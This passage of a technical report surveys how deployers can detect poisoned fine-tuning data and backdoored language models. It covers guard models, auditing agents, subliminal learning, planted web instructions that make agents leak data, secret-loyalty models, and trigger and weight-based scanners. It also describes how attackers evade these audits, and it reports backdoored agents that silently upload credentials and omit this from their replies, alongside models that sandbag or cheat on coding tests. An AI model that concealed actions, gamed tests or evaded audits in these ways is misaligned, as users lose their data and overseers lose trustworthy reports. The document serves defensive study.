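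The filter still succeeded in four of the seven cases, where the tuned model behaved about as it would have without the attack. One of these was the negative slant on Biden. Fourteen bad examples survived the filter and made up 0.15% of the remaining data. Without the filter, 52 bad examples had made 40% of answers negative, even though they were a smaller share of the data. This again suggests that the number of bad examples matters more than their share, although the ones that survived may also have been the mildest.

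Losing 82% of the clean data may be acceptable for general instructions, since Yan and colleagues cite evidence that a small set of good examples can be enough. The loss would be harder for Larkfield because its 11,790 examples would shrink to about 2,100, and the filter might remove the unusual complaints its model most needs to learn from.

Guard models, which are language models trained to recognise unsafe text, are a more obvious tool for screening tuning data. Boisvert and colleagues ran four of them over the data used to train their two agents to leak private information.

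| Guard model | Web tasks: bad flagged | Web tasks: clean flagged | Customer service: bad flagged | Customer service: clean flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0% | 0.9% |
| AprielGuard | 3.2% | 0.6% | 4.3% | 6.3% |
| Qwen3Guard | 1.0% | 0.8% | 0% | 0.2% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 7.5% | 9.3% | 7.8% | 51.8% |

None of the guard models is usable for this purpose. GPT-OSS-Safeguard flagged more of the bad examples than any other model, but it flagged clean examples even more often. It reacted to customers' addresses and card numbers, which appear in ordinary support conversations. The guard models look for harmful content, but a tool call that sends customer details somewhere may be harmful or may be what the customer asked for, depending on the rest of the conversation and where the details go.

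### What the false alarms cost

Even a much better screen produces mostly false alarms when bad examples are rare. Suppose that 52 of 52,000 examples are bad, and that a screen has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. Then

bad examples caught: 0.90 × 52 ≈ 47
false alarms: 0.01 × 51,948 ≈ 520
bad examples missed: 52 − 47 = 5.

About one in twelve of the 567 flagged examples is bad. Somebody has to read them to find the bad ones, unless the holder is willing to delete them all, which in this case would remove only 1% of the clean data.

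Assuming a reviewer takes two minutes per example and costs $40 an hour, reading the 567 flagged examples takes about 19 hours and costs $760. Reading all 52,000 would take over 1,700 hours and cost about $69,000. The cost depends largely on the false positive rate. Draganov and colleagues tested a language model that looked for suspicious themes without knowing what the attack was, and it flagged 7.8% of a clean dataset. At that rate, the false alarms among 52,000 examples would take 135 hours to read. At the 51.8% rate GPT-OSS-Safeguard had on customer-service data, they would take about 900 hours. Long agent records would take more than two minutes each.

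Reviewers also miss bad examples, especially subtly slanted ones. If they recognised only half of the 47 they see, about 29 of the original 52 would remain in the data. In the Alpaca experiment, 26 were enough to make a quarter of the answers about Biden negative.

Sorting the flagged examples by subject and contributor before anyone reads them should help. A reviewer will probably pass one mildly critical answer about Biden among hundreds of unrelated items, but forty in a row are hard to overlook. Once the reviewer has found a few bad examples from one worker, they can use the log to find the rest of that worker's contributions, including any that the screen missed.

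### Train a trial model

Some faults are easier to see in a model's behaviour than in its data. To find them, the holder can tune one copy of a trial model on the new data and another on data it already trusts, then compare their answers to the same questions. A small trial model saves money but can miss a fault that the final model will have. The customer-service leak, for example, appeared much less often in a 3-billion-parameter model than in larger ones.

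An auditor who has the tuning data also knows what to ask the model. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, as the auditor. The setting was a company that lets customers tune its models and wants to catch those who use tuning to remove the safeguards. The agent could read the customer's data, question the model before and after tuning, run a test of harmful requests, and write code. It then gave each tuning job a risk score from 0 to 10.

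The researchers used eight harmful tuning jobs from earlier research and five harmless ones, and had the agent audit each 20 times with each set of tools. An ordinary content filter found nothing wrong in most of the harmful datasets. At a 1% false positive rate, the agent detected 23.1% of harmful jobs from the data alone and 56.2% with all its tools. When it could only question the models and couldn't see the data, it detected 1.4%.

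The audit records show that access to the data made such a difference because the agent read a few examples, noticed a peculiar marker or a cipher, and then tried it on the tuned model. In one job, 1% of the examples were harmful and the rest came from an ordinary public dataset. The agent usually missed the harmful examples when it read only a few at a time, but found them after other models had summarised the whole dataset in blocks of 100.

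These rates apply to whole jobs, so they can't be compared with the rates for single examples. They are also rough, because each set of tools had only 100 audits of harmless jobs, covering just five datasets. A 1% false positive rate therefore means one false alarm. Some of the false alarms reflected real weaknesses, because tuning on harmless data can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards. A model tuned on Kashmiri text, for instance, sometimes answered harmful requests it should have refused.

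A basic audit with access to the data and both models cost about $1, while the tuning itself cost $120 on average, so a firm can afford several audits. When another agent reviewed ten such audits and continued the investigation, it detected 49.4% of harmful tuning jobs with no false alarms, up from 5.6% for a single audit.

### Trace bad behaviour back to the examples

If the trial model misbehaves, the holder needs to find the training examples that caused it. Data attribution methods estimate how much each example contributed to a particular answer. Pruthi and colleagues introduced one of the simplest, TracIn, in 2020. It follows directly from how training works.

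Let q be the bad answer and L(q) the model's error on it, which is low when the model is likely to give that answer. A training step on example z changes the weights by −η∇L(z), where η is the learning rate. To a first approximation, the step changes L(q) by

−η ∇L(q) · ∇L(z).

If the two gradients point in similar directions, the product is positive and L(q) falls, so training on z made the bad answer more likely. TracIn adds up these products over several saved copies of the model and ranks the examples by the total.

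Influence functions, an older statistical tool that Koh and Liang brought to neural networks in 2017, estimate how the finished model would differ if training had left out a given example. The exact calculation needs a table of how each weight's gradient responds to changes in every other weight. For a model with 7 billion weights, the table would have 49 billion billion entries, so researchers use approximations. In 2023 Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic applied one to models with up to 52 billion weights. *DATE-LM*, a benchmark that Jiao and colleagues published in 2025, compared attribution methods on several tasks, including finding toxic training data, and no method was best on every task.

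Attribution can't replace the earlier checks, because it starts from a bad answer that someone has already seen. It also only ranks the training examples, so the holder still has to read the top ones and then retrain without the suspect ones to see whether the behaviour disappears.

A cruder approach is to retrain without one source at a time, which for Larkfield's three sources means three extra runs. Splitting the data by contributor keeps an attacker's examples together. Repeatedly splitting the dataset into random halves and keeping whichever half causes the fault can fail because it may separate those examples. If a random split divides the 100 examples behind the customer-service leak about evenly, the fault may vanish from both halves, because 50 may be too few to cause it.

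### Subliminal learning

These methods can all fail when nothing in a bad example relates to the bad behaviour. Cloud and colleagues showed in 2025 that a model can acquire a preference from another model's output on an unrelated subject, an effect they called subliminal learning.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design of a subliminal learning experiment. Researchers tell one model, the teacher, that it loves cats, and have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They delete any reply that contains anything except numbers and separators, and tune a second model, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining replies. When they then ask the student about its favourite animal, in many cases it names cats much more often than before, even though no reviewer could find the preference by reading the numbers.

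The original explanation depends on teacher and student sharing a base model. Suppose that both start with weights θ, and that the teacher's preference amounts to a small change δ in them. On any prompt, δ shifts the teacher's output by about Jδ, where J records how the output responds to each weight. Under a simple squared-error measure, one training step that pulls the student's output towards the teacher's changes the student's weights by ηJᵀJδ. The product of this step with δ is

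δ · (ηJᵀJδ) = η‖Jδ‖²,

which can't be negative. The student therefore moves towards the teacher's weights, or at worst neither towards nor away from them, whatever the prompts are about. If the student starts from different weights, the argument no longer applies. Cloud and colleagues' own tests across different models found almost no transfer.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that a shared base model makes the effect much stronger but isn't necessary. They trained thousands of students on number lists and compared them with controls whose teachers had no planted preference. Among 160-million-parameter Pythia models, 97% of the students that shared their teacher's exact base model gave the target animal a higher probability than any control did. Their typical gain over a matched control was 35 percentage points. When student and teacher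 had different starting weights and saw the pretraining data in a different order, 19% of students beat every control, typically by less than one point. Preferences also passed weakly between models with different architectures.

The strength of the effect is disputed. Nief and colleagues found that it depended on the adapter's size and the system prompt, and that it disappeared when they trained all of the model's weights. A Qwen student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers with the system prompt used in training, but in 13% without it, close to the untuned model's 9%. They call subliminal learning an unstable channel. Tang and colleagues got transfer when training all the weights of a very small model, so it can't be purely a side effect of adapters. But their strongest effects between different Pythia models often came after long training that also damaged the student's language. Most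 of the traits in both studies were preferences for particular animals. Egler and colleagues included a student trained on numbers from a misaligned teacher, and their auditing agent detected it less often than any other harmful fine-tuning job.

The possible defences are partial:

- A holder can compare the frequencies of numbers or words in the generated data with those from an untuned copy of the teacher. Tang and colleagues replaced a teacher's numbers with random draws that kept only their frequencies, and the Pythia students still acquired 40–92% of the preference. In OLMo models, however, only 5–36% of it survived, so there most of the signal lay elsewhere.
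- Training can skip the fragments of text that carry the signal. Schrodi and colleagues found that transfer weakened when they left out the points where teachers with different preferences would have continued differently. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) adds that the five most revealing tokens in a sequence carry about 70% of the measured difference between a biased and a neutral model. Computing that difference requires a guess at the bias.
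- The simplest precaution is to generate examples with a model from a different family, preferably one that somebody has tested.

Testing the teacher may not settle the matter either. When Tang and colleagues moved the statements of preference from the end to the start of the documents used to train a teacher, the teacher was about as biased as before but passed on much less of that bias. In those experiments the student wrote the text and learned from the teacher's scores for each possible next token, so a reviewer of the text would have been reading the student's own words. Larkfield should therefore name the model that generated its 2,400 synthetic examples and also find out what that model learned from.

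Draganov and colleagues report a related attack on ordinary instruction data that worked across model families. None of the filters in their main tests flagged more than 5.8% of the bad examples, even when they gave the filter an exact description of the attack. The result is worrying, but most of their datasets consisted entirely of bad examples, and the attack's success depended on the share of bad examples rather than their number. Buying data from several independent suppliers would therefore give some protection against this attack. They also didn't formally test whether human reviewers could spot the bad examples.

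### Harmless examples that form a pattern

In other cases the examples relate to the bad behaviour, but only when taken together. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley, Cocola and colleagues tuned models on outdated names for birds, and the models then behaved as if it were the nineteenth century when asked about other things. They also tuned a model on 90 harmless biographical facts that all fitted Adolf Hitler, though none identified him on its own. The model took on his persona and gave harmful answers on other subjects.

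The same researchers also produced backdoors in this way. They trained a model on the benevolent goals of the robot in the second *Terminator* film. When they told it the year was 1984, the setting of the first film, it adopted the murderous goals of the earlier robot. Neither the trigger nor the bad behaviour appeared in the training data, and the model derived both from what it had already learned about the films. Searching the data for the trigger would find nothing, and attribution would lead back to examples of good behaviour.

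A filter that checks examples one at a time is badly suited to such data, because each example is acceptable on its own. Draganov and colleagues tested their filters on two datasets from this research, the Hitler set and a set about Israeli dishes whose examples also look harmless individually. A language model that they had briefed on the attack found every bad example in both, with false positive rates of 0.07% and zero. The word-frequency filter caught all of the Hitler set and none of the dishes set.

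These near-perfect scores are likely much higher than a developer would get in practice, since a developer won't normally know which pattern to look for. They do suggest that the patterns are recognisable once somebody thinks of them. The holder could show a language model several hundred examples from one source and ask what they have in common, or what sort of person would have written them. These studies didn't measure how well that works when the model isn't told what to look for. Testing a trial model would probably reveal the Hitler persona, because it appeared in answers to ordinary questions, but would reveal the *Terminator* backdoor only if a tester happened to mention 1984.

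### Poisoned environments

Developers of agents increasingly collect training data automatically. A strong model, again called the teacher, carries out tasks on websites or with software tools, and the developer tunes a cheaper model on records of the teacher's actions. Someone who controls one of those websites or tools can influence the data without access to the dataset, the contractor or the developer's systems.

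Boisvert and colleagues simulated this for both of their agents. Text in a web page or a tool's reply instructed the teacher to send private information to an outside server. In some cases the teacher did so, and the student learned the same behavior from the teacher's records. In the customer-service data, 200 of 4,000 examples were bad, and the tuned agent leaked data in 100% of tasks where the text appeared again, compared with 17% for the untuned agent. In the web data, 1,242 of 54,000 examples were bad, and the tuned agent leaked data in 92% of such tasks, compared with 41% for the untuned agent.

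The web records had already passed two automatic checks, in which other models inferred the teacher's goal and kept only records that made sense. The bad records passed because they also contained useful work by the teacher.

One guard model, AprielGuard, did better here on the web data, flagging 69.3% of the bad records and none of the clean ones. That would still leave about 380 bad records, and 225 had been enough to have some effect in the earlier web experiment. On the customer-service data, AprielGuard caught only 9.7% of the bad records. GPT-OSS-Safeguard caught 20.8% but also flagged half of the clean records. It would have left 158 bad records, where 100 had previously been enough. The other two guard models caught nothing in either dataset. Boisvert and colleagues think the planted instructions manipulated the guard models too.

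A fixed rule might do better than another model. Every bad record in these two datasets contained a call that sent data to a server irrelevant to the task. The developer can list the destinations each tool may use and drop any record with a call to another one, regardless of how the planted text is worded. The log should also show every page and tool reply the teacher received, so that if the developer later finds that a website was compromised, it can remove every record involving that site. The destination rule wouldn't catch an agent that misuses a permitted tool, for instance by emailing a customer's details through the company's own mail system. To catch that, a person or model has to compare each action with the customer's request.

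## Audit a finished model without its data

A retailer that rents a support assistant, or a firm that downloads a tuned model from a hub, usually has no tuning data to screen, so it has to look for faults in the model itself. The methods it can use depend on its access to the model. A black-box audit tests a model only through its inputs and outputs, which is all a customer of a rented service can do. A white-box audit also inspects the weights or the model's internal activity, so the auditor needs the model files. Some white-box methods need a trusted copy of the base model as well, so a customer of Fin can't use them, because Fin's maker keeps its base model secret.

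### Ordinary tests and the sampling bound

The obvious test is to send the model many prompts and check its answers. If the model fails on a share p of inputs, the chance that n independently chosen prompts all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that the test leaves plausible:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

After 3,000 prompts without a failure, an auditor can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. In a service the size of Fin's, which handles two million issues a week, a rate of 0.1% would still mean 2,000 failures a week.

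The bound applies only to inputs like those tested. Suppose a trigger always activates a backdoor, and one in a million customer conversations contains that trigger. A random sample of 3,000 conversations has about a 0.3% chance of including one, so the model will almost certainly pass. The bound is still correct because the average failure rate is tiny, but an attacker who knows the trigger can send it at any time.

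In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) built agents with a hidden behavior that ordinary tests miss. They fine-tuned two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, to carry out software tasks by issuing commands. When the system message gave the year as 2026, the agent did the requested work but also ran a command that uploaded the user's credentials. It did this in at least 99.6% of 1,000 requests when the year was 2026, and in at most 0.6% of the same requests when the year was earlier.

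The researchers compared these backdoored agents with a harmless version, trained on the same conversations without the poisoned half. On TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy, the two 8-billion-parameter versions scored within 0.3 points of each other. On XSTest, a safety test, the backdoored agents scored higher than the harmless ones. The only substantial gap was on a test of social bias, at one model size, and the researchers couldn't rule out chance. These benchmarks average a model's behaviour over ordinary inputs, where the backdoored agent behaves like the harmless one.

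An attacker who carelessly uses more poisoned examples than clean ones is easier to catch, because the backdoor is more likely to fire on ordinary requests. In training runs where poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, 20 of the 27 backdoors fired on more than 2% of ordinary requests, compared with 5 of 36 in runs where clean examples were at least as numerous. If a backdoor fires on 2% of ordinary requests, 150 such requests have a 95% chance of triggering it at least once.

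An auditor can also use 3,000 prompts more effectively by sending ten under each of 300 conditions instead of making them all similar. The conditions can vary the date, the customer's account type, the language, the subject and the length of the conversation. Ten prompts are unlikely to reveal rare failures, but a backdoor usually fires most of the time once its condition holds. One that fires 70% of the time has less than one chance in 100,000 of staying hidden through ten prompts. This works only if the right condition is among the 300, which is hard to ensure.

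The auditor should check what an agent does as well as what it tells the user. In the main test of SilentCall, none of the agents' replies mentioned the upload. When the untuned model was shown the same command and its result, it mentioned the upload in over 90% of its replies. The agents had learned to omit it simply because the replies in their training data were copied from the clean conversations and never mentioned an upload.

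Raising a model's temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses each token, can activate a backdoor without its trigger. At a temperature of 2.0, the SilentCall agents attempted the upload in 2–4% of ordinary requests, while the harmless versions never did. Pallakonda and colleagues had the weights, but a customer of a rented service could try the same test if the provider allows such a high temperature. The researchers recognised the upload by searching for the exact command they had planted, whereas an outside auditor would have to notice a suspicious command among the odd output that high temperatures produce.

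A deployer can continue testing after launch by examining every tool call before it runs. Pallakonda and colleagues used a small classifier to screen the calls and a language model to decide whether the user's request justified the most suspicious ones. On 10,007 calls, together they caught every malicious upload and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate calls, compared with 16.35% for the classifier alone. All the malicious calls used the same command, though, so the test doesn't show how well the monitor would catch others. The monitor also can't detect faults that involve no tool call, such as slanted answers about a politician.

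### The secret-loyalty audits

An auditing agent can adapt its questions to the model's answers, unlike a fixed list of prompts. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) tested such an agent and five simpler techniques on models with a secret loyalty, which covertly advance the interests of a particular person or organisation while appearing to work normally.

They fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-Instruct models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters on 60,237 synthetic conversations. They trained each model to encourage users who held extreme views and wanted to take harmful action in favour of one politician. In other training examples, the user had no extreme intent or favoured a different politician, and the model refused to help.

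In 200 new conversations that met both conditions, each model encouraged the user about 70% of the time. Each did so in at most 2.5% of conversations about the specified politician without extreme intent, and in at most 1% of conversations where the user had extreme views but favoured someone else. Each model's output on ordinary prompts hardly differed from the original model's.

The five simpler techniques, which the paper calls static, used prompts written in advance. The auditors asked the model about its loyalty directly, gave it the start of a confession or of a supposedly private scratchpad to continue, prompted it without its usual chat format, and let it write both sides of a conversation. Each technique used ten prompts, with three replies sampled per prompt, for a total of 150 replies for each model at each level of knowledge. The table shows the share of replies that revealed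 the loyalty, after the researchers read every positive result and removed the false positives.

| What the auditor knew | 1.5 billion | 7 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Also the condition that activates this loyalty | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The politician, but not the condition | 4.7% | 3.3% | 6.0% |
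| Both the politician and the condition | 4.7% | 13.3% | 16.7% |

Knowing the condition didn't help an auditor who didn't know whom the model favoured. This makes sense, because a conversation that never mentions the politician can't fully activate the loyalty. By the sampling rule, zero successes out of 150 is still compatible with a true rate of up to 2%, so these techniques may work occasionally, but an auditor who doesn't know the politician's name can't count on them.

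The auditing agent, an open-source program called Petri, held 20 conversations with each model at each level. The loyal behaviour never appeared at the first three levels, and at the fourth Petri's scores were nearly the same for the trained models and the originals. When the auditor was given both the politician and the condition, the behaviour appeared in 40% of conversations with the smallest model, 50% with the middle one and 40% with the largest. But the smallest model's untuned original produced loyal-looking answers in 70% of its conversations, so an audit without a comparison model could have wrongly flagged a model that had not been trained to be loyal.

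A model's confession isn't reliable evidence either. Models often invent secret objectives when asked leading questions. The researchers warned their automated judge about this, but only 71 of the 106 replies it flagged across all the static audits were genuine confessions.

An auditor who already has the right politician and condition can confirm a suspicion by substituting other names. In a further test of the 7-billion-parameter model, the loyalty appeared in 18% of 50 replies to static prompts for the real politician and in 4–8% for four others. Finding the right combination takes much more work. An auditor with 200 possible beneficiaries and 25 possible conditions would need 100,000 Petri conversations to try each combination 20 times.

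Detection was low partly because the loyalty didn't activate reliably in conversations unlike its training data. Lamerton and Roger suggest that an attacker with better data could fix this. A more reliable loyalty would be more dangerous, but also easier to confirm for an auditor who had guessed the conditions that trigger it.

### The same fault seen from the data

Lamerton and Roger also tested whether someone with the training data could have found the problem. They diluted the poisoned conversations with ordinary ones and trained three more 7-billion-parameter models. The loyalty still activated in 55.5–64.5% of matching conversations. They then picked 100 at random from each dataset and asked a small language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to rate from 1 to 5 how concerning each conversation was as training data. The prompt didn't mention loyalties or politicians.

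| Poisoned share of the data | Replies that revealed the loyalty to an auditor who knew the politician | Conversations rated 5 that were poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 1 of 150 | 5 of 7 |
| 6.25% | 1 of 150 | 3 of 5 |
| 3.125% | 0 of 150 | 1 of 3 |

The data monitor was told nothing about the fault, yet it did better than the black-box auditors did even when they were given the politician's name. Similarly, the auditing agent that Egler and colleagues tested did better when it could read the data than when it could only question the models. For a fault like this one, a deployer may gain more by asking its supplier to have someone check a sample of the data than by auditing the model.

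These figures measure the monitor's precision but not its recall, which can only be estimated roughly. A sample of 100 conversations with 12.5% poisoned should contain about 12 or 13 poisoned ones, so the monitor apparently gave its top rating to fewer than half of them. It raised two false alarms in each sample, so precision fell mainly because poisoned conversations became rarer. If the monitor caught 40% of poisoned conversations and wrongly flagged 2% of the rest, only about one flag in fifty would be right when 0.1% of conversations were poisoned. These rates are rough because the counts are very small.

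The comparison also favours the monitor because the poisoned conversations were numerous and openly encouraged extreme acts. In the same type of model, a backdoor with a fixed trigger phrase and a fixed reply worked every time after fewer than 900 training examples, while the loyalty needed the full file of about 60,000. This is some evidence that complex behaviour takes more poisoned data than simple behaviour, a question Souly and colleagues left open. If this holds generally, a data screen will have more to find in complex attacks, unless the attacker uses examples that look harmless.

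### Searching for the trigger

An auditor with the weights can search for a trigger by choosing a suspicious output, such as a command that uploads files, and looking for the added text that makes that output most likely. Trying every phrase is impractical, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion phrases of three tokens. Search programs therefore use the model's gradients to estimate which tokens would raise the probability of the output, swap them in and repeat.

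*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) reviews the results of searches for backdoor triggers. In the Trojan Detection Challenge, a public competition, gradient-based searches recovered only about 16% of the triggers in a Pythia model, roughly what sampling random sentences could achieve. A later method that runs the suspect model under 510 different output settings detected 36 of 41 backdoored models with no false alarms.

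Another approach tries to make the model repeat its poisoned training examples. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel et al., 2026) presents a scanner that reconstructs triggers from these examples, without knowing the trigger or the planted behaviour beforehand. The scanner works only if the model memorised the examples. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) reports trying it on a backdoored model built for the study and finding only weak signs of memorisation.

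Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, ran a simplified probe of the same kind. A model backdoored through poisoned data produced its planted phrase in 31 of 39 outputs, but never the trigger. A second model, backdoored by editing its weights directly, produced neither. This fits the memorisation explanation, since the second model had no poisoned examples to memorise.

Tanveer's scanner, Neural Sentinel, tests a limited list of rare and special tokens to find those that cause unusual output or internal activity. It then inserts these tokens into realistic conversations and checks whether the model tries to start a program, download something or open a file. The scanner labels the model "backdoored" if there is a clear attempt, "suspicious" if the evidence is weaker, and "clean" if there is no such evidence.

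The test covered 22 model files, five of them with backdoors. The scanner classified four of the five as backdoored, and marked the fifth and all 17 clean files as suspicious. A deployer that rejected files with either label would have rejected all 22. If it rejected only those classified as backdoored, it would have caught four of the five backdoors with no false alarms. But zero false alarms in 17 clean files is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 16%. The scanner would also probably do worse on unfamiliar models, because Tanveer had refined its rules on these same files and some of the backdoored ones were variants of one another.

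Searches of this sort depend on a recognisable trigger and output. They would have trouble with the backdoor that Wen and colleagues tied to the length of the input, because no particular token or phrase triggers it. A search for attempts to run a program could also miss a backdoor that slants the model's answers, even if it tried the right trigger token.

### Inspecting internal activity

While a model processes a prompt, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. Auditors may be able to tell from these that the model is doing something unusual even if its output looks normal. Lamerton and Roger cite a 2025 auditing exercise by Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, in which some teams searched for a hidden objective that another team had trained into a model. Direct questions never revealed the objective under realistic conditions, but tools that break activations into more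 interpretable parts could.

Some such tools look for a pattern the auditor already has in mind. Haselhorst and colleagues developed a method that doesn't, which they call activation-matched fine-tuning. The auditor starts with a public model it believes to be clean and fine-tunes it on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts until its activations match the suspect's. It then gives both models a much wider range of prompts and measures how far their activations differ on each:

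D(x) = Σₗ ‖Rₗ(x) − Sₗ(x)‖,

where Rₗ(x) and Sₗ(x) are the activations of the matched model and the suspect at layer l on prompt x. The method takes advantage of the same property that lets backdoors survive clean fine-tuning. Ordinary prompts don't contain the trigger, so the matched model learns the suspect's ordinary behaviour but not its hidden behaviour. The two models then differ most on prompts that are close to the trigger.

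The researchers tested 12 suspect models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Eight had backdoors, two were Chinese models that might censor political subjects, one deliberately underperformed on multiple-choice questions, and one had learned to cheat on coding tests. The researchers used the same 518 groups of ten prompts for every model. One backdoor fired only when a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. The group of ordinary Harry Potter prompts ranked first even though none of them met that condition, so an auditor who read the top of the list would have learned the backdoor's subject without having to guess it.

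The score for the whole ranking gives most weight to the top places, and a perfect ranking scores 1. The eight backdoored models scored between 0.40 and 0.85, while random rankings averaged 0.31 or less. The results on censorship were much weaker, and for DeepSeek's model no relevant group ranked in the top ten.

These results come with several limits:

- A language model wrote the prompts and judged which groups were relevant, and a few groups were deliberately close to a trigger.
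- An arbitrary trigger, such as a random string, has no related subjects that could give it away. The method then works only if the test prompts happen to contain the trigger.
- If the fault shows up on ordinary prompts, the matched model learns it too and the difference disappears.
- The output is a ranking, and even a clean model has a top ten. Haselhorst and colleagues have no formal way to separate tampering from ordinary differences in how two models refuse requests.

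Haselhorst and colleagues also tested whether an attacker could hide the Harry Potter backdoor by training the suspect model to keep its activations close to the clean model's. In one version, the Harry Potter group fell from first to 31st place, but the backdoor then fired in only 48% of the cases where it should have. They count this as a failure for the attacker. A 48% success rate might be enough for someone stealing customer data, but the backdoor also fired on 8% of the prompts that should not have triggered it, which makes it easier to notice.

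### Comparing the weights with a trusted copy

An auditor with both the tuned model and its exact base model can subtract one set of weights from the other. The simplest check is to look for rows that changed far more than the rest. Tanveer planted a backdoor in Phi-2 by changing about 0.0002% of its 2.8 billion parameters. On eight test prompts, the edited model's most likely next token matched the original's at every position, but comparing the weights revealed a row whose change was 226 standard deviations above the average. This check could help detect direct edits.

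The outlier check is much less useful against poisoned data, because any fine-tuning changes weights throughout the model. Tanveer compared a model fine-tuned on poisoned data with a harmless fine-tuned version of the same base model. The largest outliers were 14.64 standard deviations above the average in the poisoned model and 14.08 in the harmless one, and the check flagged both.

Pallakonda and colleagues tried to solve this by training a harmless model with the same method and data as the suspect, apart from the poisoned examples. They used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which compares two distributions and ranges from 0 to 1, to measure how far each model's weights had moved from the base model's. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter model had moved 2.2 times as far as its harmless counterpart (0.0067 against 0.0030), and the 8-billion-parameter model about 1.5 times as far (0.0410 against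 0.0280). No single threshold would have separated the poisoned models from the harmless ones, because the larger harmless model had moved about four times as far as the smaller poisoned one. An auditor therefore needs the matching harmless model, which a deployer can't make without the supplier's training method.

### Reading a trigger from the weights

Khilar found a way to get more from the same subtraction. The method looks for the token to which the changes in the weights respond most strongly, and it never runs the suspect model. For each token k in the vocabulary, the auditor takes x(k), the token's representation as it enters a layer of the trusted base model. If ΔW is the change in that layer's weights, then

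σ(k) = ‖ΔW x(k)‖

measures how much fine-tuning changed the layer's response to k. This number isn't useful on its own, because some tokens score highly after almost any fine-tuning. The scores from two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78. The auditor therefore measures several clean fine-tunes of the same base (five are enough) and calculates

z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k),

where μ(k) and s(k) are the average and the standard deviation of the token's score among the clean models. The token with the highest z at any of the layers examined is the candidate trigger, once the auditor has discarded punctuation and short fragments.

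In one test, the phrase "Quartz ledger:" made a model agree with a user's wrong answer to a geography question. The method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens. It recovered part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium. Khilar had fixed the scoring method before creating the triggers, so it couldn't have been adjusted to fit them. The training data also included similar phrases that had no effect on the answers, so the method could not have succeeded merely by noticing unusual phrases.

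Khilar then attacked the method. Some attackers left the early layers untouched or disguised them with clean training, and the method still found most of their triggers. It failed completely against two others:

- One attacker kept the backdoor out of the first 13 layers, beyond those the method normally examines, and filled them with plausible changes. The method recovered none of 16 triggers. In the eight models where the filling was random noise, the backdoor still worked perfectly.
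- The other attacker knew the formula and trained the model to keep the trigger's score low. The method then named neither of the two triggers tested, at any of four strengths, and the attack worked as well as before.

The trigger still ranked first at some individual layer in all eight models from the second attack. A longer list of candidates would have included it, but Khilar hadn't measured how many false alarms that list would produce. The experiments used a single artificial task, and the largest model had about half a billion parameters. An earlier detector that relied only on weights separated clean from poisoned models perfectly at 1.5 billion parameters, but at 7 billion it scored 0.65, where 0.5 is chance. Success is therefore unlikely on models the size of Apex's base.

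Some backdoors may be impossible to find in the weights. Cryptographers have proved, under standard assumptions, that an attacker can give certain simple networks and image models backdoors that no efficient auditor could detect. Khilar points out that these proofs assume an attacker who constructs the weights directly. Auditors may have a better chance of finding backdoors that come from poisoned data. Kaneko has argued that if a model can learn a trigger from examples, an auditor with its weights can reconstruct that trigger. A publisher of a tampered model could have used either method, since it controls both the weights and the training data.

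Comparing a model with its base also shows only what changed after the base was trained. If Kimi K2.5 had a backdoor, Composer 2 might inherit it, and subtracting Kimi's weights would remove the evidence along with everything else the two models share. The auditor would have to examine Kimi separately, using a reference from before the backdoor was introduced.

The table orders the methods by the access they need.

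| Access | Method | Evidence | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies only | Ordinary prompts and benchmarks | 3,000 passes put the failure rate below about 0.1%; alignment benchmarks missed SilentCall | Conditions missing from the test |
| Replies only | Static prompts and auditing agents | No detection until the auditor knew the politician, and little after that (Lamerton and Roger) | Loyalties the auditor hasn't guessed |
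| Tool calls | Monitoring during use | Caught every use of one malicious command, with 1.73% false alarms (Pallakonda and colleagues) | Harm without a tool call; other commands untested |
| Weights, or an adjustable temperature | High-temperature sampling | Backdoor appeared in 2–4% of ordinary requests, never in the harmless model (Pallakonda and colleagues) | Bad output the auditor doesn't recognise |
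| Weights | Trigger search | One method detected 36 of 41 backdoored models; Neural Sentinel caught 4 of 5 but cleared none of 17 clean files (Tanveer) | Triggers without fixed wording; subtle output |
| Weights and a clean related model | Matching activations | Ranked relevant subjects above chance for all 8 backdoored models (Haselhorst and colleagues) | Arbitrary triggers; faults on ordinary prompts; models above 9 billion parameters untested |
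| Weights and the exact base model | Looking for unusually large changes | Exposed a tiny direct edit, but also flagged a harmless fine-tune (Tanveer) | Poisoned tuning that resembles ordinary tuning; faults already in the base |
| Weights, the exact base model and several clean fine-tunes | Reading the trigger | 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models (Khilar) | Attackers who know the method; faults already in the base |

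## Accept, restrict, repair or reject the model

A deployer that has run every audit it can will usually still have some doubt about the model. It can accept the model as it is, restrict what the model can do, repair it, or reject it for another. The choice depends on how much harm a hidden fault could do in that service and whether the alternatives are any better.

### One assistant, three possible models

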